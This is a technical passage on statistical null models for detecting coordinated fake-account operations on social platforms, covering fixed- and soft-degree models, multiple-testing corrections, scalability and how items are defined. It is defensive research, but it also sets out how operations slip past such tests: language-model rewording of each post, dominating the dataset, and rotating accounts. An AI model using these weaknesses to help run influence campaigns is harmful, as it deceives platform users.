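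This is good evidence that models preserving both sets of totals detect weaker patterns, at least in small tables. But the way Neal and colleagues planted the groups favoured those models. They used swaps, which change no totals, so holding activity and popularity constant removed no evidence of the groups. A real operation that pushes its own posts makes them more popular, and holding popularity constant removes that evidence. Each planted group was also half the population, more like a political party than a small cell of fake accounts.

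### When the operation produces the degrees

Suppose that 1,000 fake accounts each repost the same 50 posts, and that the data contains nothing else. Every cell of the table is 1, and no swap is possible because each account already has every post. Only one table has these totals, so every random table is identical to the real one and every p-value is 1. The fixed-degree test therefore finds no evidence of this blatant coordination.

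The test fails here because the posts' popularity comes entirely from the operation, and the null model takes that popularity as given. Account activity can come from the operation too. If an operator programs accounts to post hundreds of hashtags a day, a model that preserves activity will attribute much of their similarity to that volume.

Ecologists have argued about this problem since the 1980s. *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli, 2001) describes the "Narcissus effect", which Colwell and Winkler named in 1984 and which occurs when a null model already includes the effect it is meant to reveal. For instance, if stronger competitors have driven a finch from most islands, its row total is low because of competition. A null model that preserves this total includes part of the effect of competition, so competition looks weaker than it was. The resulting failure to detect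 a real effect is a Type II error.

Gotelli's rule is that a null model should include whatever structure the data and the biology warrant, while excluding the mechanism under test. That is hard to follow here because a post can become popular when ordinary users like it or when an operator orders accounts to share it, and the post's column total combines both kinds of shares. The review by Neal and colleagues describes the same difficulty in scientific coauthorship. Productive authors have more chances to collaborate, but collaboration also makes authors more productive, so an analyst has reason to run the test both with and without holding productivity constant.

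The share of an operation's signal that the degrees absorb depends mainly on the operation's share of the data. Suppose all accounts are equally active and only the operation's accounts share its posts. If those accounts are a fraction f of all accounts, their expected overlap on those posts under the fixed-degree model is about f² times their actual average overlap.

| Operation's share of the accounts | Share of its overlap that the fixed-degree model attributes to chance |
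|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 86% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% |

An operation that makes up a tenth of the accounts loses almost nothing, but in some datasets the operation is the majority. In the dataset that Silva and colleagues used for an operation from the United Arab Emirates, 2,822 of the 3,272 accounts active enough for testing belonged to the operation (the 86% in the table). For an operation from Venezuela, it was 475 of 579. They list as a limitation that their popularity estimates may include coordinated accounts. The harm to a ranking can still be small, since several variants of their method separated the Venezuelan operation's accounts from the others almost perfectly.

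An operation can also lose much of its signal without controlling most of the accounts, if its accounts share only some of the same posts. The 9,950 accounts from the earlier example could be ordinary users who all happened to see the same 100 viral posts. But the totals would be exactly the same if one operator ran 4,000 of the accounts and had each one share 20 posts picked at random from a list of 100. The other 5,950 accounts would share what they like, including some posts from the list. Every account would still have 20 shares, and every post on the list would still have 1,000 sharers, 800 of them fake.

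Two of the operator's accounts now overlap on four posts on average. Under the fixed-degree model, the probability of that much overlap is about 0.014, which looks suspicious for a single pair. But an analyst who tests all 49 million pairs needs a much stricter cut-off, and the simplest correction, dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, sets it at one in a billion. A pair would have to overlap on ten or eleven posts to meet it, and fewer than one in a thousand of the operator's pairs do.

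The table still contains the evidence, since about three million pairs overlap on five or more posts and the fixed-degree model predicts only about 100,000. An analyst can detect this excess by counting the pairs above a given overlap or by testing whole groups. Here the fixed-degree model weakens the evidence about each pair but leaves the evidence about the whole dataset largely intact. When every account shares everything, both kinds of evidence disappear.

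### False alarms against missed operations

Ecologists also have a name for the opposite failure, the "Jack Horner effect", which Gotelli cites as Wilson's 1995 term for null models that lead to rejecting chance even when the data is entirely random. The account-only model clearly fails this way in the example of 9,950 independent users.

In their review, Neal and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two. A null model with few constraints produces random tables so unlike the real one that even a slight pattern appears strong, which leads to false positives. Too many constraints make the random tables so similar to the real one that the analyst may miss a real pattern. Ecologists have tended to prefer strict constraints because they worried more about false positives.

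Neal and colleagues give an example in which the choice of null model determines whether a table looks unusual. They measured the table's nestedness, the degree to which its short rows are subsets of its long ones, and compared it with 1,000 random tables from each of two null models. When the random tables kept all row and column totals, the p-value was 0.186, so the nestedness was unremarkable. When they kept only the table's size and number of 1s, none of the 1,000 was as nested as the real one. Neal and colleagues point out that a researcher could choose a null model to get the answer they wanted. An investigator already convinced that certain accounts are fake could do the same, perhaps without noticing.

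For accounts, ignoring popularity produces millions of false alarms in the example above, whereas preserving it does little harm when the operation is a small minority of the data. Most of a platform's users are not working for an operator, so the fixed-degree model, or a good approximation to it, is the better default for data that covers a broad public. That default becomes doubtful when the investigator collected the data by searching for a slogan or hashtag that the operation promoted, since most of the accounts may then belong to the operation.

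### Keeping the operation out of the null model

The easiest remedy is to add ordinary accounts from the same period and topic, which lowers the operation's share of the data. By the f² rule, halving that share cuts the overlap attributed to chance to a quarter. The added accounts have to be ones that could plausibly have shared the same posts. Adding Brazilian football fans to a dataset about Cuban politics makes any two accounts that discuss Cuba look coordinated, because they share an interest that the football fans lack.

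A more direct remedy is to estimate popularity only from accounts outside the suspected group. In the example of the 4,000 fake accounts, each post on the list has 200 sharers among the other 5,950 accounts. If the operator's accounts chose posts the way the outside accounts do, two of them would have 0.14 posts in common on average, compared with 1.02 under the fixed-degree model. The probability of having five or more in common drops from 0.002 to a few in ten million.

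The datasets that Silva and colleagues used would allow this, because they pair each operation's accounts with control accounts active on related topics and dates. A new investigation has no such labels, so the investigator doesn't yet know which accounts to leave out. Controls may also include fake accounts that nobody has identified, or real users whom the operation persuaded to spread its posts. Both make the operation's posts look more popular than they would have been without the operation.

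Leaving out only the two accounts under test requires no labels, but it barely changes the estimated popularity of posts shared by a large group. If a post has 1,000 sharers, 998 still count toward the estimate. If only these two accounts shared a post, its estimated popularity becomes zero, and the null model would treat their overlap on it as impossible. The analyst has to assign such posts a small minimum popularity, and the p-value will depend heavily on that minimum.

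Suppose an analyst repeatedly removes the flagged accounts, estimates popularity again and reruns the test. Each removal lowers the estimated popularity of the posts those accounts shared, so the remaining sharers look more suspicious in the next round. A whole fan community could be flagged this way. Using the same data to pick a group and test it also makes the p-values too small. It is safer to pick suspects from one month's data and test them on the next month's, estimating popularity from everyone else.

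Some shares are impossible, and a good null model should rule them out. An account can't share a post that appeared after the platform suspended it, and an account opened long after a post stopped circulating is very unlikely to share it. In their comparison, Neal and colleagues suggest fixing such cells at 0, as for an author who was not yet alive to co-write a paper or a legislator who was absent when a bill came up. Ignoring these limits makes accounts from the same period look coordinated. Suppose the 10,000 items appeared evenly over ten months and two accounts with 20 shares each were active only in the same month. Both chose from 1,000 items, so the account-only formula gives an expected overlap of 0.4, ten times the 0.04 it gives for all 10,000 items.

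Barring cells has two drawbacks. First, if an operator opens hundreds of accounts on the same day, the opening dates are part of the evidence, and holding them constant removes some of it. Second, the sampling can fail. Suppose three accounts and three items have one share each, and account 1 is barred from item 1, account 2 from item 2 and account 3 from item 3. Only two tables are possible: accounts 1, 2 and 3 share either items 2, 3 and 1 or items 3, 1 and 2, respectively. Every swap would put a share in a barred cell, so a program that starts from one table never reaches the other. Ryser's theorem that swaps can reach every table assumes that no cells are barred. Neal and colleagues warn in their review that such extra constraints can introduce biases that are hard to detect. The soft-degree model handles barred cells more easily because it gives each cell its own probability, which the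 analyst can set to zero.

Another decision is whether to count repeated shares. This rarely matters for reposts, because a user normally reposts a given post once, but it matters a great deal for hashtags and links. Silva and colleagues count every use, so an account that used ten hashtags 50 times each has an activity of 500. If only distinct hashtags counted, its activity would be 10.

Suppose two such accounts share five of their ten hashtags, and all the hashtags are equally rare. Their cosine similarity is 0.5. If repeated uses count toward an account's degree, accounts with 500 uses typically have a similarity above 0.9 by chance, so the pair looks less similar than expected. If only distinct hashtags count, an overlap of five is very unlikely by chance, because thousands of hashtags are in circulation.

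The contradiction arises because shuffling individual uses treats 50 uses of one hashtag as 50 separate choices, but accounts, fake or not, repeat themselves. Counting distinct items avoids this problem but discards the repetition, which can be a sign of an operation repeating one slogan. A sensible compromise is to test distinct items first and examine repetition separately. Null models for tables of counts exist, but the analyst must decide whether to shuffle the counts, their positions or both, and Neal and colleagues found no straightforward criteria for that choice in their review.

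Analysts also choose how to filter by popularity and activity before they apply a null model. Silva and colleagues drop every item that fewer than ten accounts used. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes every link that only a nine-account operation shared, and those links would have been the clearest evidence against the operation.

Since none of these remedies works everywhere, Gotelli argues that no single null model is correct, and the review by Neal and colleagues recommends running several and discussing the results together. If a pair's overlap is significant under both the account-only and the fixed-degree model, popularity doesn't explain it. If it is significant only under the account-only model, the overlap is mostly in popular posts, and the investigator should find out who made them popular, for example by checking how popular they are among controls. An analyst should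 choose the models before seeing the results and report all of them, because choosing one afterwards reintroduces the temptation that Neal and colleagues describe.

Simulation can show which degrees to preserve for a particular dataset. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) call for testing null models on artificial tables that contain known amounts of pattern and randomness. For coordinated accounts, the simulated operation should add its own shares to the table, so that its posts become more popular, as they would in a real operation. If an analyst creates the operation only by swapping existing shares, as Neal and colleagues did, the degrees stay the same and the simulation can't show how much of the signal is lost by preserving them.

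## Can the test be run on large platforms?

The fixed-degree test is impractical even for datasets much smaller than a platform. Even 10,000 accounts make 49,995,000 pairs, and each pair needs its own p-value. The soft-degree model calculates these p-values from a formula instead of drawing random tables, and researchers have run it on Twitter networks of about a million nodes. But it overestimates how often unconnected accounts share rare posts, so it can miss the overlaps that matter when the posts are AI-generated.

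### Fifty million tests

Flagging every pair with a p-value of 0.05 or less could produce up to 2.5 million false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 cut-off by the number of tests, which lowers it to about one in a billion. This keeps the probability of flagging even one unconnected pair at or below 5%.

Estimating p-values that small from random tables is hardly practical. With 100,000 tables the lowest possible p-value is 1/100,001, ten thousand times too high, and reaching one in a billion takes about a billion tables. Neal and colleagues, in the supplement to their 2021 comparison of null models, calculated the computing time for only 100 accounts and 1,000 items. With 4,950 pairs of accounts, a test for both unusually large and unusually small overlaps needs a cut-off of about 0.000005. Placing a pair reliably below it takes about 734,000 tables even if none of them matches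 the observed overlap. At 0.07 seconds per table, that is 14 hours. A pair with a p-value of 0.0000038, just under the cut-off, takes 30 million tables and 25 days. At the same speed a billion tables would take more than two years, and a table of 10,000 accounts is much slower to process than one of 100. Many computers can share the work, since each can draw its own tables, but the total computing time stays the same.

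Using the plain proportion of matching tables, without adding 1 to the top and bottom, only hides the problem. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 random shuffles each, where about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. A p-value of zero passes every cut-off. With 50 million unconnected pairs and 100,000 tables, up to 500 pairs would have a p-value of zero and appear certain to be coordinated.

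A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false alarms. Saracco, Straka and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*, apply it with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The program sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value at rank i ≤ 0.05 × i / M

It then flags that pair and every pair ranked above it. With 50 million pairs, the p-value at rank 1 must be below one in a billion, as under Bonferroni, but the p-value at rank 20,000 only has to be below 0.00002. If 20,000 pairs have p-values that low, chance alone would produce about 1,000 of them, which is 5% of the list, so the procedure flags all 20,000.

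This makes 100,000 random tables sufficient, but only for detecting large operations. Since no p-value can be below about 0.00001, the procedure flags nothing unless about 10,000 pairs reach that minimum. An operation of 142 accounts that all overlap heavily has 10,011 pairs, which is just enough, but one of 100 accounts has only 4,950 and would go undetected even if all its accounts overlapped just as heavily.

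The false discovery rate also applies to pairs, but an investigator usually wants a list of accounts. If those 10,011 pairs are all genuine, a 5% rate allows about 527 false pairs as well, which could involve up to 1,054 innocent accounts, about seven times the number in the operation. Saracco and colleagues recommend Bonferroni when the analyst expects few genuine links and even one false positive would be a problem, and the false discovery rate when many links are likely to be genuine. An investigator who uses the false discovery rate should at least require several links per account, because an operation's links form a dense block and most false links are scattered.

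### Which tests to count, and how they depend on each other

Any pair of accounts with no items in common has a p-value of 1, so a program can skip the calculation for it. Such pairs may still need to be counted in M, the number of tests. *Statistically validated projection of bipartite signed networks* (2025) describes one scheme that counts all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of N accounts and another whose count depends on the observed overlaps.

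The choice of M can determine which pairs are flagged. In the earlier example of 9,950 accounts with 20 shares each, if all 10,000 items are about equally popular, the expected overlap is 0.038. About 1.8 million of the 49 million pairs therefore share an item by chance, each with a p-value below 0.04. If M counts only those pairs, the largest p-value is below 0.05, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags all 1.8 million. Leaving out the other pairs is safe only if the analyst also recalculates each p-value conditional on an overlap of at least 1.

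The tests also depend on each other, because every account belongs to 9,999 pairs. If one account happens to share several viral posts, its overlap with thousands of others rises. The Bonferroni correction remains valid however the tests are related. The standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate is not guaranteed to work under every kind of dependence, although Saracco and colleagues note the dependence and state that the control holds regardless. The original proof assumed independent tests. In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence and showed that a guarantee under any dependence requires dividing the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M, which is about 18 for 50 million tests.

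Overlaps in the fixed-degree model don't clearly qualify for the extension, because their sum is constant and a larger overlap for one pair must be offset by smaller overlaps elsewhere. The full penalty is probably excessive in practice. The more realistic danger is that false alarms are concentrated in a few datasets. An average rate of 5% can mean almost no false links in most datasets and, in a few, one account linked by chance to hundreds of unrelated accounts.

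### The soft-degree model

The soft-degree model gives every cell of the table a probability that the account shared the item. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the activities and popularities on average. The version that Saracco and colleagues use takes the one with maximum entropy. Entropy is −Σ P ln P, where P is the probability of a table and the sum runs over all possible tables. It is highest when the probability is spread as evenly as the totals allow, so this choice adds no pattern of its own. The solution assigns a positive number x to each account and a positive number y to each item, and the probability for a cell is

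p = xy / (1 + xy)

Unlike the rough estimate rc/T, this probability cannot exceed 1. A program adjusts the x and y values until each account's probabilities add up to its activity and each item's add up to its popularity. Accounts with the same activity have the same x, and items with the same popularity have the same y, so the amount of computation depends on how many different activity and popularity totals there are. In the example with 100 viral posts, every account has 20 shares, and the probabilities are 0.10 for each viral post and 0.001 for each ordinary one.

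The model then treats every cell as a separate coin flip. An account with an activity of 20 might have 14 items in one random table and 27 in another, and only the average is 20. Because the cells are independent, two accounts both share an item with a probability q equal to the product of their two cell probabilities. Their overlap is a sum of coin flips with different probabilities, which follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. A program can build this distribution one item at a time. It starts with an overlap of 0 as certain, and for each item it updates the probability of every overlap n:

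new P(n) = (1 − q) × P(n) + q × P(n − 1)

After the last item, the p-value is the sum of P(n) over every n at least as large as the observed overlap. Because this calculation doesn't use sampling, the p-value has no lower limit set by the number of samples.

The earlier three-account example shows the result. P and Q each shared one item and R shared two, while items X and Y had one sharer each and Z had two. The exact values come from the five possible tables with these counts.

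| | Item X | Item Y | Item Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P shares it, soft-degree | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.568 | 1 |
| P shares it, exact | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| R shares it, soft-degree | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.863 | 2 |
| R shares it, exact | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Both share it, soft-degree | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Both share it, exact | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The cell probabilities are nearly right, but the expected overlap is almost double the true one. Multiplying the exact probabilities still gives an expected overlap of 0.72, so the error comes from treating the cells as independent. If P and R share one item, the soft-degree p-value is 0.61 and the exact p-value is 0.4.

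### How good are the probabilities?

In the first study of their 2021 comparison, Neal and colleagues tested nine ways of choosing the cell probabilities on 384 sets of row and column totals. Each set allowed only 4 to 2,040 tables, so they could list every table and measure how far each method's probabilities were from the true ones. The two maximum-entropy methods gave equivalent results and were the most accurate on average. In the three-account example, their mean error is 0.028. Logistic regressions with an interaction term, used in some earlier work, were the least accurate. The faster of the two maximum-entropy methods, the bipartite configuration model, took about 0.026 seconds to calculate a million probabilities.

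The accuracy test used only tiny tables, with at most five rows and five columns. The evidence on speed is much stronger, because De Clerck and colleagues' work on Twitter data, described below, confirms the speed on a far larger scale.

The second study compared p-values from the fixed-degree and soft-degree models, using a table of 196 cities and the 100 international firms with offices in them. Milan and Paris had 26 firms in common, which gave a p-value of 0.0033 under the fixed-degree model and 0.0275 under the soft-degree model. Neal and colleagues tested for both unusually large and unusually small overlaps at a level of 0.05, which leaves 0.025 for each side, so only the fixed-degree model linked the two cities. Over the whole table, the fixed-degree model linked 1.2% of city pairs and the soft-degree model linked 0.4%.

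Neal and colleagues then loosened the soft-degree cut-off to find the level at which the two networks matched best. For the cities, that level was 0.12, which raised the networks' Jaccard similarity from 0.36 to 0.81. For random tables of the same size, it was 0.14. In tables of 100 rows and 100 columns, it averaged 0.13 when both activity and popularity varied, 0.09 when only activity did, and 0.06 when only popularity did. They therefore recommend a soft-degree level of 0.13 as a substitute for a fixed-degree level of 0.05.

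There is limited evidence that this recommendation works for social media. Their largest table had 200 rows and 1,000 columns, and they call for tests on bigger ones. A level of 0.13 also doesn't correct for multiple testing, and the fixed-degree level it approximates could still produce more than a million false alarms on 50 million pairs. No single conversion suits all pairs, because the ratio of the soft-degree p-value to the fixed-degree one varies. It is about eight for Milan and Paris, but about two (0.0037 against 0.002) for two accounts that share five posts in the example with 100 viral posts.

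Cimini, Carra and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections*, found similar disagreement in data on countries and the scientific fields in which they are strong. At the same cut-off, some null models kept up to ten times as many links as others. The soft-degree model kept the fewest and the account-only model (applied there to fields) kept the most. Correcting for multiple tests did not remove the differences. The networks agreed much better when each model kept the same proportion of links, which suggests that the ranking of pairs is more reliable than the p-values.

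### Why the soft model is stricter

This is partly because letting activity vary widens the distribution of the overlap. Cimini and colleagues give a formula for models that preserve only one set of totals. With K items and activities r and s, the variance of the overlap when activity varies is (K² − rs) / ((K − r)(K − s)) times the variance when it is fixed. For two accounts that each shared 20 of 10,000 items, the ratio is 1.004. For two accounts that each shared half of the items, it is 3. Cities that host many of the same 100 firms are closer to the second case. Accounts that draw most of their shares from a short list of viral posts are also affected, because those few posts behave like a small, densely filled table. In the example with 100 viral posts, a pair needs 12 posts in common to meet the one-in-a-billion cut-off under the soft-degree model, compared with ten or eleven under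 the fixed-degree model.

Rare items cause a larger discrepancy. Under the fixed-degree model, an item with c sharers counts in proportion to c(c − 1), as in the earlier formula for sparse tables. In the soft-degree model, assigning one of an item's shares doesn't reduce the number left to assign, so Cimini and colleagues' approximation has c² instead.

| Sharers of the item | Fixed-degree, c(c − 1) | Soft-degree, c² |
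|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The difference is trivial for viral posts. But the soft-degree model counts a post that only one account shared as a possible overlap, even though two accounts can't overlap on it. In the three-account example, X and Y have one sharer each and account for 0.25 of the 0.34 excess. Summed over all items, the excess is about rs/T, where T is the total number of shares.

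The choice between the fixed-degree and soft-degree models matters for machine-generated posts because a language model can write a new text for every account, so most posts have one sharer. Suppose 10,000 accounts each publish 100 posts, and the only repeats are two texts that accounts A and B both posted. Under the fixed-degree model, each of those texts could have gone to any of the 50 million pairs of accounts, so the probability that both went to A and B is about 4 in 10¹⁶. The soft-degree model gives each of the roughly one million unique posts a tiny probability of being shared by both A and B, and these add up to an expected overlap of 0.01. Two posts in common then have a p-value of 0.00005, well above the one-in-a-billion cut-off. A and B would need four posts in common to meet it.

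Deleting the unique posts first makes things worse, since only two accounts and two texts would remain, every cell would be 1, and the p-value would be 1. The unique posts have to stay in the table because they show how many other places those two texts could have gone. One possible correction is to multiply each item's q by (c − 1)/c, which sets the contribution of unique posts to zero. This is almost exact with 10,000 equally active accounts. For P and R in the three-account example, it gives an expected overlap of 0.25, which is too low this time, so an analyst should check the correction against sampled tables before relying on it.

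### Running the soft model on Twitter data

In *Maximum entropy networks for large scale social network node analysis*, De Clerck, Rocha and Van Utterbeeck (2022) applied the soft-degree model to Twitter's published datasets on information operations. Their program found the model's parameters within seconds, even for the largest networks, which had about a million nodes. The p-values were much slower to calculate, with some runs on the largest networks taking almost three days on a desktop processor, and they were difficult to hold in memory. A million accounts would make 500 billion pairs, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 4 terabytes. De Clerck and colleagues suggest calculating the p-values in blocks and using a version of the false discovery rate procedure that needs no sorting. They also suggest removing accounts or items with few shares, but this could lose useful information,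 which is the risk just described for unique machine-written posts.

A program can also reuse overlap distributions, because under the model they depend only on the two accounts' activities. If activities range from 1 to 500, there are only 125,250 combinations, so the program can calculate each distribution once and look up the p-values of all 50 million pairs.

For very large data, analysts also replace the Poisson-binomial distribution with a simpler one. *Brexit and bots* (Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco, 2021), a study of automated accounts during a UK election, used a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Saracco and colleagues show that the total error is at most twice the sum of the squared q values. In the example with 100 viral posts, this limit is 0.02, which is too large to guarantee the accuracy of probabilities near one in a billion. The actual error there is modest and makes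 the test more cautious, since for 12 posts in common the Poisson p-value is 1.0 in a billion and the Poisson-binomial one is 0.6 in a billion.

### The pooled shortcut

Silva and colleagues needed a different approach because their test statistic, the weighted cosine similarity, has no ready-made formula under either model. They shuffle their list of shares instead. Each shuffle gives an independent random arrangement, so there is no mixing time, but an account can receive the same item twice. This does little harm for hashtags, which people do repeat, but it creates impossible data for reposts. In the example with 100 viral posts, more than a third of the accounts would receive some post twice.

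Even full shuffles were too slow for them, mainly because the rarity weights have to be recalculated each time, so they simulate one distribution for each combination of two activity levels instead of one for each pair of accounts. This pooling loses no information from the null model, since the model treats accounts with equal activity as interchangeable. But all pairs in a pool depend on the same draws, so if those draws happen to contain too few high similarities, every pair in the pool looks more suspicious than it should.

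The method draws items from the list with replacement, so an item that appears there only once can still go to both accounts, which brings back the c² problem. The inflation is at most about 11% (100 against 90) for items used once per account, because the method's filter keeps only items with at least ten users. The filter also removes every unique machine-written post before the test begins, so the method can compare such posts only if an analyst first groups similar texts into one item.

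The last approximation is in the rarity weights, which the program averages over 1,000 full shuffles and then uses for every simulated pair. The observed similarity uses the weights from the real data. These weights can differ widely from the averages when a few accounts use the same item many times. If ten of 1,000 equally active accounts each used a hashtag 50 times, its real weight would be ln(1 + 1,000/10), or 4.6. A shuffle would spread the 500 uses over about 390 accounts, and the weight would fall to about 1.3. Some of the gap between the observed and simulated similarity would then come from repetition rather than from two accounts choosing the same items.

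With 100,000 draws, the method's p-values cannot go below about 0.00001, and Silva and colleagues do not correct for multiple tests. They multiply p-values across types of item and across an account's partners, and they say that the products are not calibrated p-values. For example, an account with 100 partners and a p-value of 0.5 for each has a product of about 10⁻³⁰, even though there is no evidence against it. Reviewers can use the scores to rank accounts, but not to estimate an error rate.

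### Screening first, testing second

Picking suspects from one month's data and testing them on the next month's, as advised earlier, also spares an analyst who needs an error rate most of the fifty million tests. The soft-degree model or the pooled method can rank all the pairs in January's data, and the analyst then tests only the top 1,000 on February's. The Bonferroni cut-off for 1,000 tests is 0.00005, and 100,000 tables from the fixed-degree model are enough to reach it. The program still has to shuffle the whole February table each time, but it compares only 1,000 pairs in each shuffled table. The February p-values stay valid even if the January ranking was crude, provided that unconnected accounts choose their posts afresh each month. A poor ranking reduces detections, because the analyst never tests pairs outside the top 1,000, and an operator who replaces the accounts every few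 weeks would escape the test entirely.

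## What counts as the same post when a machine can rewrite it?

Every calculation so far started from a table whose columns were already defined. On a real platform, the analyst has to define them by deciding which posts count as the same item, and that decision determines each item's popularity. If 1,000 accounts post slightly different crops of a photograph, the table can record one item with 1,000 sharers or 1,000 items with one sharer each. Language models make the choice harder because an operator can now give every account its own wording of the same message.

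### Ways to define an item

| Item | Two accounts overlap if they | What it misses | Innocent accounts that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | posted the same words | Any rewording | People who use stock phrases |
| Link | posted the same web address | The same story on another site | Readers of a popular article |
| Hashtag sequence | used the same hashtags in the same order | A list with one tag changed | People who copy a trending list |
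| Near-identical image | posted copies of one picture | Heavily edited copies | People who like a popular meme |
| Similar meaning | made the same point | Accounts told to argue opposite sides | Everyone who comments on one event |
| Source or target | reposted, or commented on, the same account | Operations that spread across many accounts | Followers of a popular account |

"Exact text" usually means text that matches exactly after some cleaning. Ichikawa and colleagues removed emoji, web addresses, mentions of other users and all spacing from posts by the Chinese-language accounts they studied. They also unified different forms of the same character and shortened long runs of a repeated character. The most common wording then covered 65,563,573 posts, about one in eight of those accounts' posts. Only 2,327 of these had matched exactly before the cleaning. However, this cleaning also treats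 posts that differ only in their link as the same item, which is right for template spam but wrong for posts whose main content is the link.

Links need similar treatment. Elmas and colleagues strip out the tracking codes that make one page appear under many addresses. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) keep only each link's domain, so any two links to YouTube would count as the same item.

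The definition of "the same post" changes both the accounts' activities and the items' popularities. Suppose an account posts one slogan 500 times with different emoji. Before the emoji are removed, it has 500 items that no other account shares. Afterward it has one item, which thousands of similar accounts also share. Its overlap with any of them is then at most 1, which is unremarkable for such a popular item. The fixed-degree test is therefore weak against the crudest spam, where counting repetitions works better.

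### Splitting and merging

In the fixed-degree model, an item with c sharers adds c(c − 1) to the sum used to compute every pair's chance overlap, so one item with 1,000 sharers adds 999,000. If the matching rule splits that item into 100 versions with 10 sharers each, they add 100 × 10 × 9 = 9,000 in total, less than a hundredth as much. The split also reduces the observed overlaps, because the single item links 499,500 pairs of accounts and the 100 versions link only 4,500.

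The harm from counting each version as a separate post depends on who shares which version. If users pick up versions at random, the observed and expected overlaps fall together, so the test stays fair but has fewer overlaps to use. If an operator gives all its accounts the same rare version, splitting helps. In the earlier data with 9,950 accounts and 20 shares each, two given accounts have about a 1 in 100 chance of both sharing a post with 1,000 sharers, and about a one in a million chance of both sharing a version with 10 sharers. A crop or watermark that only ten accounts use is therefore much stronger evidence than the picture itself, and a program that merges all the crops discards that evidence.

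Merging has the reverse effect. Pacheco and colleagues compared accounts by the tweets they retweeted, whereas Elmas and colleagues compared them by the accounts they retweeted. Suppose a politician publishes 100 posts and a different ten people retweet each one. Treated as separate items, the posts contribute 9,000 ordered pairs of accounts. Treated as one source, they contribute 999,000. The coarser item can expose accounts that boost the same politician through different posts, but it also links all the politician's admirers, so the null model must account for many more innocent overlaps.

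### Merging near-identical images

Analysts can use evidence to set a matching rule for images, though that evidence has limits. People crop, recolour and watermark images as they share them, so matching only identical files would count one picture as many items.

Elmas and colleagues used BLIP-2 to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers. The more alike two images look, the smaller the distance between their embeddings. The researchers then labelled 618 pairs of images by hand as exact duplicates (106 pairs), near-duplicates, meaning the same image with small changes (36), or different images (476). They plotted precision, the fraction of matched pairs that really were copies, against the distance cut-off and chose a cautious cut-off of 10, which gave a precision of 0.98.

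Recall, the fraction of real copies that the rule finds, was much lower, at 0.64 for exact duplicates and 0.48 for exact duplicates and near-duplicates together. Each works out to about 68 pairs, since there were 106 exact duplicates and 142 copies in all. If both recall figures come from the same labelled pairs, the rule found practically none of the altered copies, which were the reason for using embeddings.

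The precision figure is also less reliable than it looks. One or two of the 476 unrelated pairs fell under the cut-off. The full collection has 268,434 images, which make 36 billion pairs, almost all of which must be unrelated. Even one wrong match per million pairs would produce 36,000 wrong matches. Wrong matches can also chain, since a program that joins A to B and B to C puts A and C in the same item whether or not they look alike.

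Elmas and colleagues chose to miss some copies rather than risk false matches, which is reasonable when a false match could put an innocent account on a list. But missed copies reduce the overlap between accounts that did post the same picture. The pipeline also drops any item that fewer than five accounts used, so a picture disappears if its copies are split into groups of four accounts. This may partly explain why no image links survived their final cut-off. It can't be the whole reason, because the hashtag links, which need no such matching, disappeared too.

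### Fifty accounts, twenty messages

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 accounts with 20 posts each, and one operator runs 50 of them. In the simplest operation, all 50 accounts post the same 20 messages word for word, and everyone else writes original posts. Any two of the operator's accounts then share 20 posts, while the expected overlap under the fixed-degree model is about 0.0005, so the test easily detects all 1,225 pairs of the operator's accounts.

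Now each account posts the same 20 messages in its own wording. These posts appear in the table as 1,000 different texts with one sharer each, instead of 20 texts with 50 sharers each. The exact-text overlap of every pair falls from 20 to 0, so every p-value becomes 1. The operation is as coordinated as before, but choosing another null model, drawing more random tables or loosening the cut-off makes no difference because the table no longer contains evidence of the coordination.

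When rewriting is imperfect, just two identical long texts can expose a pair of accounts if everyone else's posts are unique, as in the earlier example with a million unique posts. Matching short texts are weaker evidence. Thousands of unconnected people will write "so true" under a video, so an analyst who counts that phrase as an item should expect many accounts to share it.

Elmas and colleagues compare posts by their individual words instead of their whole texts. They drop the common words and treat each remaining word as an item. A rewritten post often keeps the names and slogans of the original, so the two still share some items. But people who discuss the same subject also use the same names and slogans, whether or not they are coordinating.

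### Merging by meaning

The obvious way to handle rewriting is to merge posts that make the same point. Text can be embedded as pictures can, so a program can group texts with nearby embeddings into one item. In the example, merging the 1,000 rewritten texts back into 20 messages restores the overlap of 20.

Merging rewritten posts can link unrelated accounts when other people make the same points. Suppose an earthquake happens and 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts each write one post about it in their own words. As exact texts, these are 5,000 items with one sharer each, and they add nothing to the overlap between any two accounts. If the program merges them, they become one item with 5,000 sharers, which 12.5 million pairs of accounts have in common. The account-only model ignores popularity and puts the expected overlap of two accounts at 0.002, so at a cut-off of 0.01 it would flag all of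 those pairs.

The fixed-degree model avoids this error because it takes the item's popularity into account. It puts the probability that two accounts both share the earthquake item at about 0.25, so nobody looks suspicious. But if fifty fake accounts spread a rumour about the earthquake, the model counts them among the item's 5,000 sharers, and sharing the item is almost no evidence of coordination.

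How much of an operation can still be detected after merging depends on how many of its messages each account pushes. Suppose 2,000 ordinary accounts also make each of the operator's 20 points, so that two accounts have an expected overlap of about 0.84. If every fake account makes all 20 points, the observed overlap of 20 is still far beyond chance. If each makes only four and fills the rest of its timeline with unrelated posts, two fake accounts share 0.8 points on average, which is about what the null model expects.

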